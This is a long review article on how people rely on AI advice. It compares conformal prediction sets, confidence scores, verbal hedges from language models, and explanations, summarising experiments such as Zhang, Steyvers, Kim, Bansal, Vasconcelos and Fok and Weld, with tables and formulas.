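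Most of the benefit came from sets with a single option. Such a set is in effect a confident recommendation, whereas the top-three list shows the same option alongside two wrong answers. Consistent with this, when another 50 people judged emotions with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.8 options instead of 2.5, their accuracy was only 56.9%. They did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but they saw fewer sets with one option.

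A simple formula shows where sets can fail:

final accuracy = (share of sets with the right answer × how often people then pick it) + (share without it × how often people find it anyway)

On the emotion task, people shown the sets chose the right answer 59.1% of the time. The sets contained it 91.8% of the time, so people picked it in at most 64% of the cases where it was available. The model's top choice was right 67% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it without reading the comment. The model alone also did better than people on the Wikipedia names. But when a set had several options, participants couldn't tell which was the model's top choice, because the researchers deliberately withheld its ranking and probabilities.

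This trial shows that sets of varying length are better than sets of fixed length, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It didn't test the most obvious alternative, a single recommendation with a confidence score. The paper also doesn't report overreliance. Cresswell and colleagues found that people chose an answer from the prediction set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the share of sets that contained the right answer. But this doesn't show that people chose answers outside the set when it lacked the right one.

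*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with AI choices shown with confidence scores. (A different Zhang led the income-guessing study.) In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 images, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI help. The others saw the model's top choice with a confidence score, its top ten choices with scores, or a prediction set sorted by confidence but shown without scores. Four of the images were ordinary photographs. The researchers had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the model's training data.

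They also divided the images by the probability the model gave to the true label and by the size of the set. The model's top choice was right on all the easy images. The table shows people's accuracy where the paper reports it for all three AI displays.

| Images | Average length of set | Top choice with score | Top ten with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
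| Degraded, easy | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the hard ordinary images, people with prediction sets were 74% accurate when the sets had about eight labels and 53% accurate when the sets had about 51. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long lists take too much effort to search, but the images with longer sets may also have been harder for people. When people with sets answered incorrectly on ordinary images, their set contained the correct label 60% of the time.

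On the degraded images, sets reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The model's top choice was wrong on 19 of the 20 hard images, and people who saw only that choice were right less often than people with no AI (17% against 24% in one group of images, and 41% against 52% in the other). The wrong recommendations led them away from answers they would have found themselves. People who saw sets avoided this. On the easy images, where the top choice was always right, people who saw sets found the right label ten percentage points less often than people who saw only the top choice.

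The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Averaged over the two groups of hard, degraded images, people were 19 points more accurate with sets than with the AI's top choice alone. On easy images, they were 10 points less accurate with sets. The two displays would break even if about 66% of images were easy, and above that share people would be more accurate with a single recommendation. This is a rough figure from 40 images that the researchers selected, but it suggests why sets could suit unfamiliar conditions better than routine work.

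The sets' advantage in unfamiliar conditions depended partly on which images the researchers picked. The guarantee that a set contains the right label 90% or 95% of the time doesn't hold for degraded images. Sets for the hard degraded images still contained the right label nine times in ten, both because they grew to 30 or 91 options and because of the selection of images. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate tended to be around 80% in other selections. Under a different change in conditions, the model could assign high confidence to wrong answers and produce short sets that omit the right one, and people might then trust the sets too much.

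The two trials conflict less than their main results suggest. Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 or 20 possible answers, mostly familiar cases and sets of about two options, and compared the sets with a longer list without scores. Zhang and colleagues used a task with 1,000 possible answers and sets of up to about 90 options, and their other groups saw the model's confidence. In both trials, people did best with short sets. On ordinary images, a long set mostly gives people more wrong answers to consider, but when the AI's top choice is usually wrong, searching a long set can still be better than accepting that choice.

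Some designers go further and allow people to choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, which suggests that this restriction can improve accuracy when the model is well calibrated. By the formula above, people get every case wrong where the set lacks the right answer, but they can no longer choose an answer outside a set that contains the right one. The restriction would be much riskier on images like the degraded ones, where the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

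### A recommendation with no stated strength

Many AI systems show only a recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people interpret such advice. The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the unknown way a person's real age is turned into a recommendation. The 377 participants each saw 160 faces. For each face, they estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

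About half of the participants also learned how reliable the AI was. It recommended "Over 21" for 83% of people who really were over 21 and, wrongly, for 30% of those who were under. This information is enough to weigh the advice as evidence with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (0.83 ÷ 0.30) = old odds × 2.8

Someone who starts at 45% should move to about 69%, and someone who starts at 2.5% should move only to about 7%. This assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's and that the person's first estimate is well calibrated.

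People did almost the reverse. Those who started between 40% and 50% moved up by about eight points, while those who started at 10% or below moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%. Those already above about 62% hardly moved on average. These figures fit a simple rule well. After seeing "More likely Over 21", people moved about halfway from their first estimate to 62%, or stayed where they were if they were already above it. They seem to have treated the message as a claim their estimate should satisfy, rather than as evidence with a certain strength. Learning the AI's reliability made little difference to this pattern.

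The large moves from extreme estimates may have been sensible. People's first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so someone who said they were 97.5% sure was probably overconfident. Overall, though, people moved too little. Their final estimates were on the right side 66% of the time, while the AI's recommendation was right 76% of the time.

The message also left out the model's probability for each face, so a face at 51% produced the same "More likely Over 21" as a face at 99%. Telling people that the AI is right about three times in four doesn't show them that difference, and neither would a hedge on every recommendation. Kovach and colleagues didn't show anyone the individual probabilities, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would have weighed those any better.

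## Does it help when a language model expresses doubt in words?

Chatbots usually answer in prose without a confidence score for each claim, so readers have to judge from the wording how confident the model is. They judge this poorly because wrong answers tend to read much like right ones. Adding hedges changes what people believe and accept, but whether it improves their decisions depends mostly on whether the hedges appear in wrong answers and whether readers can act on the doubt.

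### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people using three models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer, but didn't show this to participants.

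In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates of how likely the models were to be right were much worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

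The second gap is in discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5 on the usual measure.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 with only a nine-word sentence.

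The researchers showed each question with every kind of wording, so the stated confidence in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the ratings where they happened to agree, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations for all three models. This is a simulation, and no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently informative.

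The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave a final answer after seeing the model's, and they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not have a better one. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. If a model gives its answer a 40% chance on a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of 20%, so someone with no knowledge of the subject should keep the model's answer however doubtful it sounds.

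### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Doubt is more useful on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means giving the other. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. All participants could look up whatever they liked.

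One of the AI groups saw no hedges. The second saw first-person hedges on half of the answers ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the third saw impersonal hedges on half ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI, accepted fewer of its answers and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, none statistically significant. That difference in significance doesn't by itself show that first-person hedges work better.

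Kim and colleagues chose these two forms partly because Oba and Berger had found in marketing research that a hedged claim is more persuasive in the first person. In the medical experiment, first-person phrasing seems to have made the doubt itself more persuasive.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues attributes the gain in accuracy to less overreliance. The design supports this. For yes-or-no questions,

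accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × acceptance of right answers + share that are wrong × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

People accepted the AI's answers less often overall, but their accuracy rose. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, accuracy would have stayed the same if acceptance of right and wrong answers had fallen equally. Acceptance of wrong answers must therefore have fallen more than acceptance of right ones.

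That balance could easily reverse with a more accurate AI. Suppose hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and of right answers by 4. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy rises by 3 points (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4). If it is right 80% of the time, accuracy falls by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4), because there are many more right answers to reject.

Kim and colleagues also added hedges to answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The improvement must have come from how people responded to the hedges, most likely by thinking harder or checking other sources. Microsoft, where Kim and colleagues did most of this work, now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

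The strength of the wording matters a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answers to trivia questions when different phrases introduced them.

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
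| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied less on answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure", which expresses fairly high confidence, than on those introduced with "I would answer", which doesn't indicate any level of confidence. A hedge as strong as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost eliminates reliance, which is useful only if most of the answers it introduces are wrong. (These rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.) Xu, Song and Lee (2025) also studied how language models' expressions of uncertainty affect the people they advise. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, cite that study and Kim and colleagues' as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

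### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether hedges help people tell an AI's correct choices from its incorrect ones. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI chose. 210 participants read these exchanges from the describer's side and decided whether to accept the AI's move, undo it, ask the AI to explain it or give a more specific instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

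| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

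With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. When the researchers also added expressions of doubt to roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points and acceptance of right moves fell only slightly. People then did about as well as those who could see the board. The 21-point drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with about 42 people in each group.

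No real system could place hedges that way, because it would have to know which moves were wrong. The version that a real system could use relied on the AI's own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues asked the model for a probability for each of the 24 pieces and measured how spread out these were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

They added a hedge whenever H was above 1.34, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even split between four pieces. This rule hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well.

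People accepted hedged moves less often, whether the moves were right or wrong. They accepted 41% of the wrong moves that were hedged, compared with 57% among people who saw the same moves without hedges. For right moves that were hedged, the figures were 49% and 87%. The groups were too small for either difference to be reliable on its own, but there is no sign that people could tell when a hedge was misplaced. They also accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the rule had failed to hedge, compared with 56% when no move had a hedge. If that small difference is real, people may treat the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

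This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that randomly placed hedges improved accuracy. But Kim's participants could search for the answer, while the puzzle participants had only the text of the exchange and got no explanation even if they chose to ask for one. Badly placed hedges can still help if they prompt people to check the answer, but if people take hedges at face value, the hedges help only when the model is good at identifying its own errors.

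By default, models are not very good at signalling their errors in words. Tao and colleagues collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and used them to train a small program that turns wording into a score. They then measured how well the wording of various models separated right answers from wrong ones. The results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, were typical in that asking for hedges helped:

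| Set of factual questions | Ordinary answers | Asked to hedge when unsure | Asked for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

On two of the three sets, the model's numerical confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its verbal hedges did. The model's ordinary sentences therefore leave out some of what it can report about its own reliability. Tao and colleagues also improved a small model's hedges by training it on suitable examples.

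Newer models don't necessarily express more doubt unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to GPT-5.5, it asked for clarification on 6% of turns and hedged on fewer than 1%. When the researchers added lookalike pieces to the board, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 dropped sharply, but their stated uncertainty barely rose. In many of the errors, the model moved its confidence to a single lookalike instead of spreading it across several. A hedge based on that stated uncertainty would be missing when the user most needs it.

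### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single hedge at the start may be too coarse. Developers can instead mark the doubtful parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three levels of detail on 192 people, most of them with university degrees and none with medical jobs. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of them. The answers came from GPT-4o mini and were the same for everyone, and participants could click on the AI's links or search the web. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

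- no display of uncertainty;
- one score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar;
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less sure of the word.

The table gives the paper's estimates. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

| Display | Overall acceptance | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
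|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised acceptance, although the researchers meant all three displays to convey doubt. Acceptance rose about as much for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6 points), so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. Accuracy didn't improve because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. With a more accurate AI, shading would have raised both accuracy and the number of errors accepted, as with Display A in the opening example.

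Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading reassures people about the rest of the answer. There is also a problem with what it measures. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities within each word and displayed

uncertainty of a word = 1 − e^(average log probability of its tokens)

For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an uncertainty of 0.40. This measures the model's uncertainty about which word comes next, not about whether the claim is true. "Large" may get a low probability only because "big" fits equally well, while a false drug name can get a high probability. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check, and others called it visual noise.

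The diagram of steps didn't change acceptance, but people who saw it clicked on links less often (31.8% against 55.7% with no display) and searched the web less often (24.7% against 34.2%). The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain, because the paper also gives rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong answers in the same group, which can't average to 31.8%.

People checked less with the diagram, but it may have helped them decide when to check. With it, they searched on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right. Without a display, searching didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So most of the searches that people skipped seem to have been on answers that were right. People still weren't more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant who reported checking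 carefully and being very confident got half of the questions right.

The score for the whole answer did not significantly change acceptance or checking, though it made people less confident in their final answers, as did the diagram. If the score affected acceptance at all, it led people to accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges worked better on similar questions, perhaps because a sentence in the first person is harder to ignore than a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants were also wary from the start, and many wrote that they already knew AI systems make mistakes, so a warning had less to add. The researchers also sized their study to detect a doubling of the odds of acceptance, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

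Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's overconfident estimates largely uncorrected to reproduce what people see in current systems, but they adjusted the scores in the diagram with an existing method. The estimates for individual words came from token probabilities, while those for the steps and the whole answer came from the model's own reports. Because the three displays differed in more than their level of detail, the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results comes from detail alone.

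Earlier work on highlighting was more encouraging. Kim and colleagues cite studies of AI code completion (Vasconcelos and colleagues) and AI search (Spatharioti and colleagues) as evidence that marking uncertain parts of an output can encourage appropriate reliance, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated. But Vasconcelos and colleagues titled their paper *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, and Villavicencio and colleagues based their shading on generation probabilities. Highlighting may also suit code better than medical answers, because a programmer can run or edit a marked line immediately.

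### What "very likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the model uses it for one probability and the reader takes it to mean another. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several earlier studies in which people gave probabilities for phrases. Their table lists 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. The phrases range from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, with "toss-up" at 0.50.

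They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express doubt in words, converted the words to numbers with the human table, and checked whether the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The numbers did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where, if anything, it worded its wrong answers more confidently than its right ones.

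Duan and colleagues found that models often use words of uncertainty to mean something substantially different from what people mean by them. For instance, models tend to use "possible" when their uncertainty is much lower than that of a person using the word. A reader who gives the word its usual meaning will then reject too many right answers. If a model uses "very likely" for answers that are often wrong, the reader will accept too many wrong answers.

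Their remedy is to learn what each phrase means when a particular model uses it. The method, called VOCAL, gives each phrase a number c and chooses the numbers that minimise the average of

−z × ln c − (1 − z) × ln(1 − c)

where z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If each answer contains a single phrase, the best c is just the share of answers with that phrase that were right. Suppose a model writes "very likely" in 200 answers and 140 of them are right. Then its "very likely" means 70%, whatever people take it to mean. For rare phrases, the method also borrows information from phrases with similar meanings. A table like this belongs to one model, so developers would need to check it again whenever they replaced the model.

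People don't fully agree with each other either. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded. Only 12,762 ratings were left after they removed those more than one standard deviation from the average that careful raters gave for the intended level of confidence. Some of the removed ratings were careless, but many probably reflect real differences in how people read the same sentence, in which case no wording will mean the same thing to every reader.

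Adding a number is one way to reduce this ambiguity. Microsoft's guidance gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of a first-person hedge, the form that worked for Kim and colleagues. None of these experiments compared a phrase on its own with the same phrase plus a number, so the added effect of the number on people's decisions is unknown. The number would have to come from the model's record of accuracy, as in VOCAL, and not from the dictionary meaning of the phrase. If a model's "very likely" answers are right 70% of the time, "very likely (70%)" would correct the impression that they are more reliable than that, while "very likely (95%)" would strengthen it.

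## Do explanations help people reject wrong recommendations?

Most experiments on explanations have found either no effect on people's acceptance of wrong AI recommendations or an increase. In the clearest exceptions, the explanation made the answer itself quick to check. Explanations could help people catch errors because a wrong answer will often have bad reasons behind it. A loan officer who sees that an applicant's age counted most towards a rejection, for example, can set the recommendation aside. But people may also take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality, which would make them accept more recommendations, right or wrong.

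### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Zhang and colleagues repeated their income-guessing experiment with explanations in place of confidence scores. For each stranger, participants saw the model's prediction and a bar for each of the eight facts. Orange bars showed how far a fact pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000, and blue bars showed how far it pushed the other way. When the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out, the model's confidence is low, so the chart still indicated confidence.

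Only nine people saw these explanations. The study compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen a confidence score. People with explanations switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence, whereas scores had made people switch more when the model's confidence was high. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups and was, if anything, lower with explanations. The paper doesn't report switching separately for right and wrong predictions.

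With so few people, only a large effect would be detectable. If switching rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of nine has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Explanations could then have raised or lowered switching by 10 or 15 points without the effect being detected.

The comparison between explanations and scores is more informative, because scores made a detectable difference in groups of the same size. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p < 0.001 for that comparison but p = 0.028 for its overall test of the three groups. With groups this size, that overall result means no pair could differ at a level much below 0.02, so the p < 0.001 probably comes from treating each person's repeated decisions as independent. The researchers also recruited the nine people separately instead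 of randomly assigning everyone to a display.

The researchers suspect the explanations didn't help because people only checked whether the longest bars made sense, without adding up all the bars. In two cases shown in the paper where the model was uncertain, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason is sensible, and it would often be the main one when the model was confident too.

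In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison, with 1,626 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering law-school admission questions. After screening, each group had about 100 people. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions, so that people had something to gain by correcting it. Participants saw the recommendation without first giving their own answer. On the reviews, they learned the right answer after each case.

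Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's confidence score, so the experiment tests what explanations add beyond the score. For the reviews, the explanations were coloured highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law questions, they were short arguments that a researcher had written using a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. When they also saw highlights explaining that answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

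These totals combine two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Each beer review had only two possible answers, so people must have accepted more recommendations of both kinds, right and wrong. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, a small rise in how often people accepted right recommendations could offset a much larger rise in how often they accepted wrong ones.

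The exception was book reviews, where accuracy when the AI was wrong was about 5% higher with explanations than with the confidence score alone, a difference of less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's errors on these reviews were easy for people to spot. Participants may have noticed these errors and learned to give the AI's recommendations less weight.

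The researchers also tried highlighting reasons for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%. The 25 reviews below this threshold included seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The highlights apparently didn't help them tell the seven wrong recommendations from the 18 correct ones.

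Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Only 17 people, about 5% of those with explanations, said they had used them to check its reasoning. Another 29 said the highlights helped them read faster.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh up whether checking is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments it probably wasn't, because going through the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photograph is about as hard as estimating the calories in the meal. A simple way to write the idea is that checking pays when

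chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking corrects it × reward for a right answer > cost of checking

The researchers tested this with mazes, which they could make harder by enlarging them. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. The usual explanation was a line through the maze to the recommended exit, and when the exit was wrong, the line always crossed a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

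| What the researchers varied | People | Acceptance of wrong exits |
|---|---|---|
| Marked path or answer alone, on small, medium and large mazes | 340 | Lower with the path on large mazes, no clear difference on small or medium ones |
| Marked path or the same path in words | 340, half of them from the row above | Lower with the marked path on medium and large mazes |
| Path that stops at the wall, or turns blue after it | 286, of whom 31 were new | Lower than with the answer alone, and 0% with the blue path |
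| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each right answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

On small mazes, people could easily find the exit without help, so the path saved them little work. On large mazes, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. If the paper's estimates are in log odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit on a large maze were almost six times as high without the path (e^1.74 ≈ 5.7). The estimate for medium mazes was in the same direction, but its interval included zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report acceptance of right exits separately.

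The written directions ("left, up, right, up" and so on) described the same path, and anyone with enough patience could have traced them to the wall. Overreliance was no different with the directions than with the answer alone, so most people apparently didn't do this.

When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw this version. The design also isn't realistic, because software that can detect that its path crosses a wall wouldn't recommend that exit in practice.

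By the formula, checking an AI that is wrong 20% of the time is worth at most 10 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus. The effect of the bonus fits this, although everyone worked under both rates of pay, which may have made the difference more noticeable. With the 50-cent bonus, a check is worth at most 2.5 cents if the AI's answer is 95% likely to be right, and at most 20 cents if it is 60% likely to be right. People can therefore use a confidence score to decide which answers to check, even on tasks where they shouldn't overrule the AI without checking.

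In a final experiment, 76 people chose between two ways of solving mazes. They could see only the AI's answer and earn 100 credits, worth at most 10 cents, or also see an explanation and earn less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find out how much people would give up for an explanation. Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a marked path than for written directions, and 17 credits more for a marked path in a medium maze than in a small one.

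The account could also explain why the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, such as making people wait for the advice, reduce overreliance, because they make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. But mazes are unusually well suited to explanations. A path contains everything a person needs to check the recommended exit, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that it revealed every error.

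### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

Marking the path through a large maze helps people check an AI's answer, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. A list of influential features usually doesn't make checking easier. In one example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is a good reason to expect a positive review, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover this, a person has to read the rest of the review, which is the original task. Highlighting can help when the highlighted text is enough to verify the answer, such as a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says where Albert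 Einstein was born.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why lists of features rarely expose errors. The AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, or a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead someone to reject both. Occasionally a reason is bad enough to cast serious doubt on the answer, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Noticing this takes some medical knowledge, so explanations may work differently for physicians than for crowd workers.

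Verification can help even when the AI is better than the person on every kind of case, where a confidence score can't. If people can tell perfectly whether the AI's answer is right, and otherwise solve the problem alone, then

final accuracy = AI accuracy + (1 − AI accuracy) × human accuracy

This assumes that people are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. An AI that is right 75% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time would then reach 91% together. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time can help a little. In Fok and Weld's example, it raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

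As evidence, they list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five tests but not in the other 24. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five of the first group, but in only three of the 24. In those three, people did just as well with a recommendation and a confidence score as with an explanation.

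This split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same trivia experiment among those where people with AI help did not beat the AI alone. The five tasks, which include mazes and factual questions, also differ from tasks like predicting crime in other ways, such as having answers that nobody can reasonably dispute.

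Fok and Weld's account implies that an explanation doesn't need to describe how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through a maze is just as useful if the software found the exit by some other method. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the system's reasoning, and much of their work aims at this. Faithfulness matters for finding faults in a model, but Fok and Weld think it matters much less for a single decision.

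### Explanations written by language models

When a language model explains an answer, the explanation is usually more text from the same model, and it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations led people to rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they were given clickable sources. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

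The verification account explains the advantage of sources well, because a link lets readers check the answer against something outside the model. Readers can notice an inconsistency without an outside check, but it helps only those who do notice it, and they will have fewer such warnings as models write more consistently.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one at a time. In the study, 27 master's students each worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025, which explained its answers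 in a few lines of text. In the other, it was a specialised image network, and the explanation was a heatmap of the areas that most affected its output.

| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. An appendix splits 206 decisions by whether the AI was right. When it was right, students accepted its answer 64.8% of the time before seeing the explanation and 62.0% after. When it was wrong, they had the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

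The study had 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The small rise in confidence may also have little to do with the content of the explanations, since no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation. The percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 decisions (52%), although the researchers had told students that its accuracy was about 76%. These seem to be only the decisions in which the student had first disagreed with the AI, so they show how people handle disagreements, not how useful the AI was overall.

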